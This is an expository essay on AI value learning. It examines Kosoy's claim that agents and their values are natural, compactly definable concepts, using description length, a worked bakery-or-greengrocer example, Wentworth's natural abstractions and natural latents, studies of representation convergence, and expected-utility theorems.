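# Learning Other Agents' Values: Do Agency and Values Have a Simple Structure That a Learner Can Use?

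## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Value learning means trying to work out what someone wants from what they do, say and turn down. People do this every day, and economists do it when they estimate demand from purchases. Computer scientists have tried for decades to build machines that do it, largely because nobody knows how to write down what people want in a form that a machine could safely act on.

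In this field, an *agent* is a system whose behaviour can be understood as pursuing goals given its beliefs. Its *values* are the things it is trying to bring about, or would choose for their own sake. A person fits both definitions, and a dog surely does too. A firm perhaps does, and a thermostat does only if the definitions are read loosely.

Whether agency and values have a simple structure is an open question. If they do, a learner could learn once what it is for something to have values, then use that understanding to find the values of whoever matters. Otherwise, learning a person's values is more like memorising a very long, irregular list, with no way to tell when it is complete.

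### The exchange of June 2022

The question in this form comes from an argument on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and the risks of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted *AGI ruin* (2022) there on 5 June of that year. It lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with at least human ability in all areas, would be lethal. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition with a new introduction, keeps the passages that matter here nearly unchanged.

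Cognition, he argues, has a relatively simple core structure. That is why general intelligence exists at all, instead of a heap of unrelated special-purpose tricks, and why a brain that evolved for life on the savannah could get people to the Moon. He sees no such simple core in alignment, the job of giving a machine goals that its makers would endorse. His gloomiest verdict falls on the most ambitious version of that job, a machine that pursues what people would want after ideal reflection and that nobody can then stop. Nobody will manage this on a first try, he writes, because "the thing you are trying to teach is too weird and complicated". (The first try matters so much to him because he thinks a failure with a powerful enough system leaves nobody around to make a second.)

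The contrast rests on an argument about feedback. A wrong belief leads a machine to make wrong predictions, and training on those predictions corrects the belief, but a machine with a wrong goal can still predict everything perfectly. Beliefs therefore tend towards one answer, while the choice of a goal has what he calls "unbounded degrees of freedom".

Vanessa Kosoy, research lead at CORAL, a group that works on the mathematics of learning agents, replied in the comments. She accepted Yudkowsky's premise about cognition but drew a different conclusion. She wrote that a big chunk of what one would have to teach is neither weird nor complicated. It is "find this other agent, and what their values are". She argued that agents and values are *natural concepts*, for reasons closely tied to the simple core that Yudkowsky had described. Natural concepts are ones that many different learners would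 form, whatever they care about, because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful.

Her comment leaves the link between the two fairly implicit. One possible argument is that a theory of why cognitive machines work has to include what counts as working, which differs between a chess program and a foraging animal. The theory therefore needs a variable for the goal, and if it covers all such machines, it needs a general account of what a goal can be. If the whole theory is short, that account is short too. This argument is plausible, but it has a gap, because a theory can include a variable for the goal without giving a method for inferring the goal of a machine found in the wild. For example, the theory of bridges has a variable for the load, but an archaeologist who finds a ruined bridge may still not know what load its builders had in mind.

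Kosoy does expect the stronger thing. She has compared the theory of agency she hopes for to the theories of probability and computational complexity, which are also simple and mathematical. She expects this because her current outline is simple, meets requirements that seem natural, and lets her prove nontrivial theorems. Mathematicians often trust signs like these, with some justification, but such signs fall well short of a finished theory. She also granted that her explanation was not very legible.

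Her reply also moves part of the task from the values side of Yudkowsky's distinction to the beliefs side. What another agent wants is a fact about the world, and a machine with a wrong belief about it will eventually mispredict what that agent does. The machine therefore gets the same feedback on this belief as on its other beliefs, though it could learn what the agent wants without caring about it.

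Yudkowsky and Kosoy are closer than their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky's verdict already covers indirect methods, since "what people would want after ideal reflection" is itself an instruction to get the answer from people. Kosoy claimed only a big chunk, not the whole, and admitted that her own proposal had weird and complicated parts. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, replied that her claim must be true to some degree but that "big chunk" went too far. Yudkowsky and Kosoy disagree about how much the simple part accomplishes.

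### Long lists and short descriptions

The usual formal measure of simplicity is *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity. The description length of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has a very small K, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because no program that outputs it is much shorter than one that lists every toss.

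Now let V stand for everything that one particular person values, with all the exceptions and trade-offs: which jokes are cruel, how much sleep a friend's wedding is worth. A program that prints V from nothing has to be long if V is irregular, and nobody in this argument doubts that it is. But suppose that the program may consult W, a good model of the world with the person in it. Then there is another way to get V:

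V = f(W, p)

Here p picks out the person, and f is a general rule that takes any agent in W and gives that agent's values. The program has to contain only f and p, so

K(V | W) ≤ K(f) + K(p | W) + c,

where K(V | W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs V when it has W to hand, and c is a small overhead for joining the parts. With invented numbers: if V takes ten million bits to list, f takes ten thousand and p one thousand, the indirect description is about 900 times shorter than the list.

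The information in V is still in W, mostly inside the person's head, and the learner has to extract it. The phrase "the 1987 Oslo telephone directory" is also short, but it is useless to anyone without a copy of the directory. The designers now need to supply only f and p, and the learner gets the rest from observation.

The brevity of the phrase "the values of that person" doesn't show that f is short. English speakers have human brains, which already contain whatever machinery is needed to interpret the phrase. A computer starts without that machinery, so f has to specify everything, including what makes one lump of matter an agent and another not. If the only workable definition of "agent" turned out to be a long list of things that humans happen to treat as agents, much of the saving would vanish. Changing the programming language alters K by at most a constant, but that constant could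 be large enough to include a full description of human psychology.

The pointer p also needs a definition, and Kosoy has proposed one. In her scheme, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), the AI looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from running. The programmer who switched it on is one, but a number of other people presumably are too, so a classification step has to narrow down the candidates before the AI assists anyone. Much of the admitted weirdness arises here, from what Kosoy calls acausal attack. The AI might come to give weight to the hypothesis that a distant, hostile intelligence is simulating it, and could then mistake that intelligence for its creator.

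### What the claim does not say

Human values can still be complex if this claim is true. Kosoy calls humans' specific goals a complex accident of evolution. In the notation above, the claim requires only f to be small, and K(V) is as large as before.

Even if the claim is true, a learner could understand what people want without being kind to them. Con artists are good at working out what people want, and they use that knowledge to rob them. If "what she wants" is a natural concept, then a thief, a nurse and an advertising agency will all form it, because forming it does not depend on how they plan to use it.

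Kosoy's claim is consistent with *orthogonality*, which the introduction to MIRI's edition describes as the idea that intelligence can in principle serve any compact goal, so AIs are "not automatically nice". The claim does not predict that any sufficiently clever AI will come to share human values. A general f would apply to a human, a chess program, or a machine that cares only about paperclips, and would give a different V for each. There would be little use for f if all capable minds ended up with the same values.

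### A walk home

The remaining terms are easier to explain with an example. On her way home from work each evening, a woman comes to a fork. The left street passes a bakery, where she buys a pastry if she goes that way, and the right street passes a greengrocer, where she buys fruit. Both routes take the same time. An observer watches for twenty evenings and sees her go left on seventeen.

Her *policy* is a full description of what she does in each situation, including ones the observer never sees, such as when the bakery is shut for the holidays or a friend is waiting outside the greengrocer's. The twenty evenings show a small sample of it.

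A *reward function* assigns numbers to states and actions. Suppose a pastry is worth 3 to her, fruit 2, and an empty bag 0. Turning left has no reward in itself, so its worth depends on what she expects to find. If she thinks there is a probability q that the bakery still has pastries, turning left is worth 3q on average. The greengrocer always has fruit, so turning right is worth 2. Turning left is therefore better when q is above two thirds.

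That gives two kinds of number, the reward of an outcome and the expected value of an action. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that neither is a complete account of an agent's values, because reward can also lie in how a mind divides up the possibilities. We may learn something about the woman from the fact that she sees the evening as a choice between two treats and never considers walking past both shops.

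A *utility function* assigns numbers to whole outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Here the utility of an evening is the sum of its rewards, so the difference between utility and reward is hardly visible, but it is clearer in longer problems, where rewards arrive step by step. At least in this case, only the proportions matter, so she would make the same choices with 30 and 20 in place of 3 and 2.

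In expected utility theory, as the dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* describes it, a rational agent has two parts, beliefs and preferences. In the example, q is the belief, and the numbers 3 and 2 express the preferences. The observer sees neither, so if the woman starts to turn right in November, the observer can't tell whether her tastes have changed or the bakery has begun to sell out by five.

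The observer also can't see how she gets from beliefs and tastes to a choice of street. Her *planner* is the procedure, including its biases, that turns her reward function into her policy. The textbook planner picks the option with the highest expected utility. The thesis *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* starts from that rule and aims at a framework for real systems, which all have limited resources. With a different planner, she might follow whatever smell reaches the fork.

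She might also be very cautious. Kosoy describes such a planner, part of her own theory of infra-Bayesianism, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of the AI-risk podcast AXRP. The planner considers a set of probability distributions and takes the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. Suppose the woman knows only that q lies between 0.5 and 0.95. Turning left is then worth anything from 1.5 to 2.85, turning right is worth 2 for certain, and the cautious planner goes right every evening. A planner with the same tastes and information that uses the midpoint of the range values the left turn at about 2.2 and goes to the bakery.

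Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system starts with a reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner observes behaviour and infers the reward function. An observer who assumes that the woman is a textbook planner and expects the bakery to be well stocked will conclude from her seventeen left turns that she likes pastries better than fruit. This observer must explain the three right turns in some other way, such as by a wish for variety. An observer who assumes that she means to buy fruit but gives in to the smell of bread can explain the same seventeen evenings by swapping the two rewards. A reward function is *identifiable* when the evidence determines it uniquely, apart from differences that don't matter, such as using 30 and 20 instead of 3 and 2, so the woman's reward function is not identifiable from her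 route alone.

### Five premises

Kosoy made her claim in a forum comment and did not set it out as a numbered argument. To support teaching an AI to serve people by way of the general relation between agents and values, the claim needs something like the following steps.

1. Agency has a compact definition. Some short rule, applied to a model of the street, picks out the woman and leaves out the lamp posts.
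2. The relation between an agent and its values has a compact definition too. This is the rule f, and it has to work for dogs and chess programs as well as for her.
3. A learner can recover particular values through that relation, from evidence that it can actually get.
4. This works for humans, who are only partly coherent. The woman may prefer pastry to fruit at six in the evening and regret it by nine.
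5. Designers can make the result the system's goal, and not just one more thing that the system knows.

Even the compactness of agency is disputed. The title of a LessWrong post, *Agency is not a natural kind*, denies that agency is a natural division of the world. A commenter replied that agency is a useful scientific concept, and so has as good a claim as many concepts in biology to be a natural kind in the philosopher W. V. Quine's sense. That may be right, and usefulness would explain why many learners form a concept. But Kosoy also needs agency to have a short definition, and many useful concepts in biology have none; "species" is the standard example.

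A definition of the relation between agents and values might be short because it leaves something out. Bensinger asked Kosoy whether a mind that feels better or worse from moment to moment, but has no machinery for choosing actions, wants anything. She first answered that the description is incoherent. She then said that "want" may have two meanings, a natural one tied to the core structure of cognition and a human one that evolution left us with, and that such a mind wants nothing in the natural sense. She argued that an AI should go by the natural sense because people would end up acting on it anyway under ideal conditions, but she also said that this is true more or less by definition. Her argument therefore won't persuade people who suspect that the definition omits part of what they care about, including those who think pleasure and pain matter whether or not anything acts on them.

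A short definition may still be unusable for a learner. Description length measures a program's size, not its running time, so f could fit on a page and take longer than the age of the universe to compute. Evidence is a separate problem, and Yudkowsky's list includes a version of it. People who rate a machine's outputs make predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts those errors. Similarly, a learner that only has to predict which street the woman will take does not need to distinguish her tastes from her temptations.

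Bensinger objected mainly to the last two premises. He argued that humans are not coherent enough for the inference to be easy, and that getting a concept into a system's goals is much harder than getting it into its beliefs. Kosoy agreed that a concept's naturalness does not by itself help get it into a system's goals. She plans to find a precise mathematical formalization of the relation and hard-code it into the AI's design, so f has to be short enough for people to discover, check and get right. A designer who hoped to instil the goal through training would instead need training to tend to produce f rather than one of its many neighbours, such as "whatever makes the woman say that she is satisfied".

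## What it means for a concept to be natural

Kosoy's claim depends on there being natural concepts. "Tree" and "temperature" seem natural, while an object made of a lump of Jupiter, a lump of Mars and part of somebody's hat, an example from AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, does not. Explaining the difference is harder. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has probably made the most developed attempt, and he calls natural concepts *natural abstractions*.

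### A summary of what matters far away

A tree has an enormous number of molecules, and the position of each one affects the molecules next to it. Someone on the far side of a field can't detect these effects, because the random motion of the air in between masks them. They can detect only a fairly short list of facts: there is a tree, it is an oak, and it is about ten metres tall. Wentworth defines a natural abstraction as a summary of all the information about a thing that is relevant to anything far away, where the summary doesn't depend much on what exactly counts as far away.

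Part of the support for this is a result he calls the telephone theorem. It applies to any world in which things directly affect only their neighbours, as they do in ours. If we draw a series of closed surfaces around the tree, one inside the next, any influence the tree has on distant things must pass through all of them. Information about the tree can be lost at each surface but not restored, as in the children's game of telephone. Far enough out, the only information left is whatever passes through the surfaces almost perfectly, which is usually very little. For example, a closed water bottle contains something like 10²⁴ particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation.

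The *natural abstraction hypothesis* adds that many kinds of mind, if they face pressure to perform well in our world, will converge on roughly the same abstractions, and that these are mostly the ones humans already use. When Wentworth gave the interview, his theorems covered only how information travels in the physical world and did not yet deal with minds.

He based the claims about minds partly on how fast children learn words. There are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, so finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled images, but a baby needs only one or two. Babies must therefore already have a very short list of plausible meanings when they hear the word. That seems right, but every baby has a human brain, so the argument is better evidence that humans converge on the same concepts than that minds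 in general do.

### From trees to human values

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth used this idea to argue that an AI might learn human values without much help. He starts with a simulation of some people that tracks every molecule. The simulation predicts everything they do, so it contains their values in the same sense that their bodies do. In the notation of the previous section, it is a perfect W. But predictive power alone doesn't supply f, the rule for finding the values among the molecules, and without that rule nobody could give those values to another machine as a target.

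He then replaces "human values" with "trees". A molecule-level simulation of a forest also contains the trees without identifying which parts are trees. Yet neural networks that learn by prediction do represent trees simply, often as the activity of one neuron or as one direction in the space of the network's internal activity. This happens across a range of designs and datasets, so it can't be a quirk of one of them. Wentworth attributes it to the limited room real networks have to pass information around. The simulation doesn't need summaries because it carries every detail forward, but a network has to predict distant things from a summary, and the natural abstraction is the summary that lets it do so.

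Human values may be a natural concept even though evolution assembled them from whatever rules of thumb helped people's ancestors to reproduce. Evolution assembled trees just as haphazardly, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction because it leaves out the details that make no difference elsewhere. Wentworth thinks "human" is natural for the same reason. Values would then be one component of what there is to know about a human, as a branching pattern is for a tree.

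The comparison with branching patterns is the weakest step in the argument. A branching pattern is visible from across the field, but a person's values affect distant things only through her actions, which also depend on her beliefs and habits. Nothing in the argument shows that a good predictor would store the values separately. Wentworth recognized some of this. His main doubt was about how to treat properties of natural abstractions, as opposed to the abstractions themselves.

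Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems, trained to predict, would end up with a simple representation of human values. If one did, he gave a 10–20% chance that later training on human feedback would make it aim at those values. Together, these estimates give the whole path roughly a 10% chance in the short term, and he suggested maybe half that for the long term. The feedback has to be good enough for human values to explain it, yet so noisy that the system never finds the better explanation, the procedure its trainers used to collect the feedback. Wentworth acknowledged that there may be no data that meets both requirements.

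He has since narrowed the claim in forum comments. He now endorses the view that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, meaning the things people care about, such as trees and windows, as opposed to fluctuations in quantum fields. He is agnostic about the values themselves, mainly because they differ so much between cultures, and he concedes that the 2020 post explained the distinction badly. He also now reads the 70% as his estimate for the hypothesis together with the claim about inputs, and has raised it to at least 85%. But the post itself attaches the 70% to a simple representation of the values, so that figure is no longer a reliable guide to his view of the values themselves.

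The distinction matters because two people can agree completely about what pastries and bakeries are while only one of them wants a pastry. Natural inputs give a learner the right concepts for describing preferences. This helps a great deal, since the learner can ignore all the possible preferences about quantum fields, but it still has to find out which of the remaining preferences a person has.

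Kosoy needs f, the relation between an agent and its values, to be natural, rather than one person's values or a concept like pastries. In his AXRP interview, Wentworth contrasts mathematical abstractions, such as agency and information, with physical ones, such as "water bottle" and "sunglasses". He thinks a good theory of abstraction plus some mathematics should be enough to define agency, while defining "water bottle" may also take a lot of data about this particular world. By this distinction, f would be a mathematical abstraction, and one woman's list of likes and dislikes would be closer to a physical one. It would still help Kosoy in practice if the inputs to a person's values were natural, because a learner whose model of the street has no variable for pastries can't represent a taste for them.

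### Two conditions on a hidden variable

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) replaces the imprecise term "far away" with two conditions on a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model uses to explain the data but that nobody observes directly. For a bent coin, let X₁ be the results of the first thousand tosses and X₂ the results of the next thousand. The obvious latent variable Λ is the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads.

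The *mediation* condition is that the two parts of the data are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from seeing the first. The *redundancy* condition is that either part is enough, on its own, to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0,

where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Real cases are approximate, so in practice one asks for the remaining uncertainty to be small. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature is the standard example. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no information about another chunk some distance away.

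The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. This is because the mediator must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes any redundant variable.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate how good the approximation is for the coin, assuming that the bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The bias mediates exactly. The redundant variable is the side that came up more often in the first batch, which one can nearly always guess from the second batch. After seeing the second batch, the average uncertainty about that side is 0.058 bits. A rough check gives about the same answer. A thousand tosses are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority side is in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of a half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then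 about one bit. The error in the theorem is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

The bias itself is only approximately natural. No finite number of tosses reveals all its decimal places, so anyone who wants to recover it from one batch has to round it. If they round too coarsely, the batches still carry information about each other that the rounded number leaves out.

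The theorem leads to a result about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and each have a latent variable that mediates between the two. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent. If hers is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's variable, as a mediator, determines it. The converse holds because Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since knowing all of X₁ trivially makes the two batches independent, or he might use X₂. To be sure in both cases, Alice needs a variable that she could recover from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's variable is natural too, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept in different notation.

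This improves on "relevant far away", but the guarantee is still too weak for the 2020 argument. It ensures only that Alice's concept is *some* function of Bob's, and functions can be arbitrarily complicated. If Bob stores a thousand raw tosses, he has to count the heads to estimate the bias. Wentworth gives a more extreme example in his interview. A system could encrypt all its inputs, work on what looks like noise, decrypt the result and perform just as well. He therefore expects simple representations to come from pressure towards robustness, not from good performance alone. Wentworth and Lorell add that a system with limited bandwidth should tend to use natural latents because these are the smallest mediators, though this is an intuition they have not proved.

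Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only when some quantity can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity.

### One person's separate choices

The woman who walks home past the bakery or the greengrocer is a good test case. Let X₁ be her routes on 500 evenings and X₂ her routes on the next 500. Let Λ be the answer to a simple question about her values, whether she likes pastries more than fruit. Is Λ a natural latent?

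It fails the redundancy condition. Suppose an observer considers two accounts of her equally likely: she prefers pastries, or she prefers fruit but gives in to the smell of bread. On both accounts she turns left on 85% of evenings. After 500 evenings the observer knows the 85% quite accurately but still considers the two accounts equally likely. The remaining uncertainty about Λ is one bit, the same as at the start. For the coin, it was 0.058 bits.

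Her tastes also fail the mediation condition, because they don't account for everything that the first 500 evenings have in common with the next 500. An observer who already knew her tastes could still learn from the first 500 how well the bakery keeps its shelves stocked, or how strongly smells affect her, and use this to predict the next 500.

Her tendency to turn left roughly passes the test. It is a fact about her policy, and it works like the bias of the coin. Any model that fully explains the evenings will determine this tendency, whether or not it contains anything that could fairly be called "tastes".

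More varied data would help somewhat. Let X₁ be her walks home and X₂ her votes, her restaurant orders and what she spends on her sister's wedding. Her beliefs about the bakery are no longer common to both, because they do not affect how she votes, but most of her taste for pastry is lost too. The remaining common factor might be patience or a dislike of risk, and it is unclear whether these belong to her values or to her planner.

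A better division gives each half a broad sample of every kind of choice she makes, just as Wentworth and Lorell group the rolls of a die into two halves to get tighter error bounds. Either half may then be enough to learn most of what is stable in how she chooses. But that includes her lasting beliefs and biases as well as her values, and the two conditions give no way to separate them.

Kosoy could reply that a learner can get the division from other agents. If beliefs, values and a planner are also the best way to explain dogs and chess programs, a learner that has seen many agents has a reason to divide the woman's bundle the same way. The natural latent would then be the general form that agents share, and no single person's choices would have to reveal it. This is a reasonable hope, but nobody has yet proved that it holds, and it assumes that agency is itself natural, which is disputed.

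### Too many concepts, or the wrong observer

Charlie Steiner has objected that there are too many natural abstractions. Someone who studies people closely could use "human values" to mean what people say they want, what they actually pursue, or what they would endorse after reflection, and all of these might be useful for prediction. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if more of the efficient learning algorithms favour it and if it is easier to find in efficient models of the world. AI systems would then mostly use the most natural version. The post guesses that this version is a minimal summary of the values people would be happy to see a powerful system pursue, containing only what the different models of those values share.

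A commenter pointed out that a system would then learn something other than the values people wanted it to learn, which sounds like the original problem. The reply, given without an argument, was that optimising for the minimal summary would still be existentially safe. I'd be surprised if an argument were easy to find, because a summary of what several models share leaves out the points on which they differ, so a system that optimises for the summary is unconstrained on those points. The same problem applies to Kosoy's f, since there may be several short rules that take an agent and return something like its values.

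A different objection is that abstractions depend on the observer. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that for any abstraction one system forms, someone could build another system that observes the same world through different senses and never forms it. For example, a system that can't detect colour will have no concept of blue. Wentworth accepts that abstractions depend on data. He replies that people who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, but they will recognise it as a distinct kind of thing as soon as they are standing in it.

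A critic objected to Wentworth that the pressure of a gas is useless to someone who cares only about where one particular particle will be. Wentworth answered that the particles move chaotically, so nobody with realistic instruments can predict that particle any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow. The critic took this as a concession, since it makes what counts as natural depend on the precision of the instruments. Both seem to be right. Naturalness depends on what a learner can observe, but learners with very different interests can still have similar limits on what they can observe.

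Yudkowsky's version of the objection is more serious for values. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects its concepts to differ more from ours when they concern actions, and most when they are *reflective*, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, a machine with no experience of effort might have no concept that matches "easy to understand". He counts human values among the reflective concepts. One reply is that any AI that deals with people has human minds in its environment, so if it has to predict them it will need some variable for what they want, whatever its own mind is like. This is fair, but an AI could predict people without distinguishing their tastes from their temptations.

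Much of the disagreement arises because it is unclear what data the learner has. Many alien civilisations would presumably have the concept of a sphere. Hardly any would have a concept of the exact shape of a human body until they met some humans, and then they would all need a shorthand for it. Modern human values seem more like the human body than the sphere. A learner with plenty of data about people today might well find them, but one that had studied only stars and gases, or only medieval villages, would not. Kosoy can accept this, because she needs only the relation between agents and values to be like the sphere. The learner can find a particular person's values once it has met that person.

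### Whether trained networks converge

If the hypothesis is true, networks with different designs and training should come to represent the world in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models' internal representations converge as the models become more capable, even between models of images and models of text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite that work as evidence of convergence. More recent results support a narrower version of the claim.

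Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measurements exaggerate convergence in two ways. A wider network uses more numbers to represent each input, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. A deeper network has more layers and so more chances to match by luck, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper.

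They correct the score by repeatedly shuffling the data, so that the pictures no longer go with the right texts, and measuring the similarity again. If s is the original score and τ is the score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts.

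Measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data did badly after the correction. For linear CKA, a common one, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Measures of local neighbourhoods did better. They count the overlap between an image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its text's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, which would be about 1% by chance. Their correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

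In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think this comparison changes two things at once, because the local measure also ignores exact distances, while the global ones use them. They built a global measure that ignores distances too. For each model, it joins all the items with the shortest possible network of links, then counts the links that both networks share. On this measure, convergence survived the correction and generally grew with capability. Convergence weakened when they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, and the trend with capability flattened as they made this requirement stricter.

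Both groups therefore find agreement about which things are related, but much less agreement about distances. The disagreement about distances doesn't necessarily count against natural latents, since two variables can determine each other without having the same geometry. The agreement on neighbours is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any particular concept is present in both models, let alone that the concept meets the two conditions. Such tests are also limited as evidence about minds in general, because people produced the pictures and texts, so convergence on them is hard to tell apart from convergence on human ways of seeing things.

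*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. Work on brains has the further problem that recordings are noisy and scarce and people's anatomy varies. However, *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a method that recovers a shared space from neural data without relying on an artificial network.

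Most of this research is about static images and text, whereas agency and values concern how systems act and what happens as a result. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) considers models that predict how an action will change a situation, and describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored.

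## Whether rational choice implies a utility function

If many learners would form the concept of what an agent wants, someone should be able to describe what kind of thing a want is. Decision theory has had an answer since the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few conditions acts as if they gave each outcome a number and always took the gamble with the highest average. If all capable agents had values of this form, much of f, the rule that takes an agent and returns its values, would already exist. A learner would only have to fill in the numbers.

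### The theorem

Let X be a finite set of outcomes. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over X, and p, q and r below are lotteries. Write p ≽ q if the agent finds p at least as good as q, and p ∼ q if it is indifferent, meaning that p ≽ q and q ≽ p. The lottery αp + (1 − α)r gives p with probability α and r otherwise. In a common modern form, the axioms are:

- *Completeness*: for any p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
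- *Transitivity*: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- *Continuity*: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, there is a probability α for which αp + (1 − α)r ∼ q.
- *Independence*: for any r and any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

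where the sums run over X. The function is unique apart from its zero and its unit. For any positive a, au + b works as well as u, and nothing else does.

The proof also shows how to measure u. For the woman at the fork, we assign 1 to her best outcome, a pastry, and 0 to her worst, an empty bag. By continuity, she finds fruit for certain as good as some gamble between a pastry and an empty bag, and the chance of a pastry in that gamble is the utility of fruit. She turned left when the probability of a pastry was above two thirds, so fruit gets 2/3, which matches the earlier scale of 3, 2 and 0 divided by three. By independence, we can replace fruit in any larger gamble with a two-thirds chance of a pastry. Every lottery therefore reduces to some chance of a pastry, and she prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

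With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but 500 numbers determine the agent's preferences among all of them. Those numbers may follow no pattern, so the theorem makes only the format of the agent's values simple, which is all Kosoy needs.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table, but nobody is given the probability that a bakery will still have pastries at six o'clock. In the 1950s Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities as well as utilities from choices. His agent chooses between *acts*, where an act f assigns an outcome f(s) to each possible state s of the world. He gave axioms under which there is a probability distribution P over states and a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected value of u(f(s)) under P. Roughly, if the woman would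 rather win £10 if the bakery has pastries than if a coin lands heads, she thinks pastries are more likely than heads, and finer comparisons narrow her probability down to a number.

With Savage's method, a learner who could offer the woman side bets on the bakery's stock could tell a change in her tastes from a change in her beliefs. But the method assumes that a prize is worth the same to her in every state. If £10 is worth more to her on days when the bakery is shut, her bets reveal only the product of the probability and the value, so many pairs of beliefs and tastes fit the same choices.

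### Money pumps

The theorem gives no reason to expect that any real agent meets the axioms, and people often violate them in experiments. Those who cite the theorem usually add two claims. The first is that capable agents will meet the axioms, because agents that don't will lose out. The second is that the resulting u is what the agent values.

Money pumps are the main argument that capable agents will be coherent. Suppose the woman prefers a pastry to fruit, fruit to a bread roll, and a roll to a pastry, and would pay 10p to swap any of these for the one she prefers. She starts with a pastry and £3. A trader offers her a roll for the pastry and 10p, then fruit for the roll and 10p, then a pastry for the fruit and 10p. She accepts all three offers, and now has a pastry again but only £2.70. After ten rounds she has a pastry and no money. No utility function fits her preferences, because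 u(pastry) would have to be greater than itself.

She loses only if she judges each offer separately and doesn't notice that the trader keeps coming back. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, point out that the argument is advice, which amounts to asking the reader, "you wouldn't fall into this trap, would you?" They regard a descriptive theory that rests on such advice as metaphysics. They are more sympathetic to the argument that traders with incoherent beliefs may go broke or be too few to move prices in financial markets, because market data can test it. The corresponding claim about AI would be that training removes incoherence wherever it lowers reward. This is plausible, but it also implies that incoherence could survive if it does not lower reward in training.

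Blume and Easley also warn that if preference only describes an agent's choices from one collection of menus, a value learner can't infer what the agent would choose from a new menu, even if the observed choices are perfectly consistent. To predict a new choice, the learner has to assume that something stable lies behind the old ones.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that coherence is too easy to satisfy. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be a whole history of the world, with everything the robot does in it, and define

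u(h) = 1 if the robot takes the action that its policy prescribes at every step of h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot maximises expected utility perfectly by twitching. For any policy, the same construction gives a utility function that the policy maximises. Even the woman's choices count as coherent, because getting the pastry back after three swaps is a different history from never giving it up, and she may prefer the history with the swaps.

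Shah's construction seriously weakens the idea that agents are forced to have goals, because it shows that an agent can be impossible to exploit, and have a utility function, without pursuing anything people would ordinarily call a goal. It also shows that having a utility function isn't enough to make an agent's values compact. The robot's u contains its whole policy, so the shortest program for u is about as long as the shortest program for the policy, and a learner who finds u doesn't get a much shorter description of the robot's behavior.

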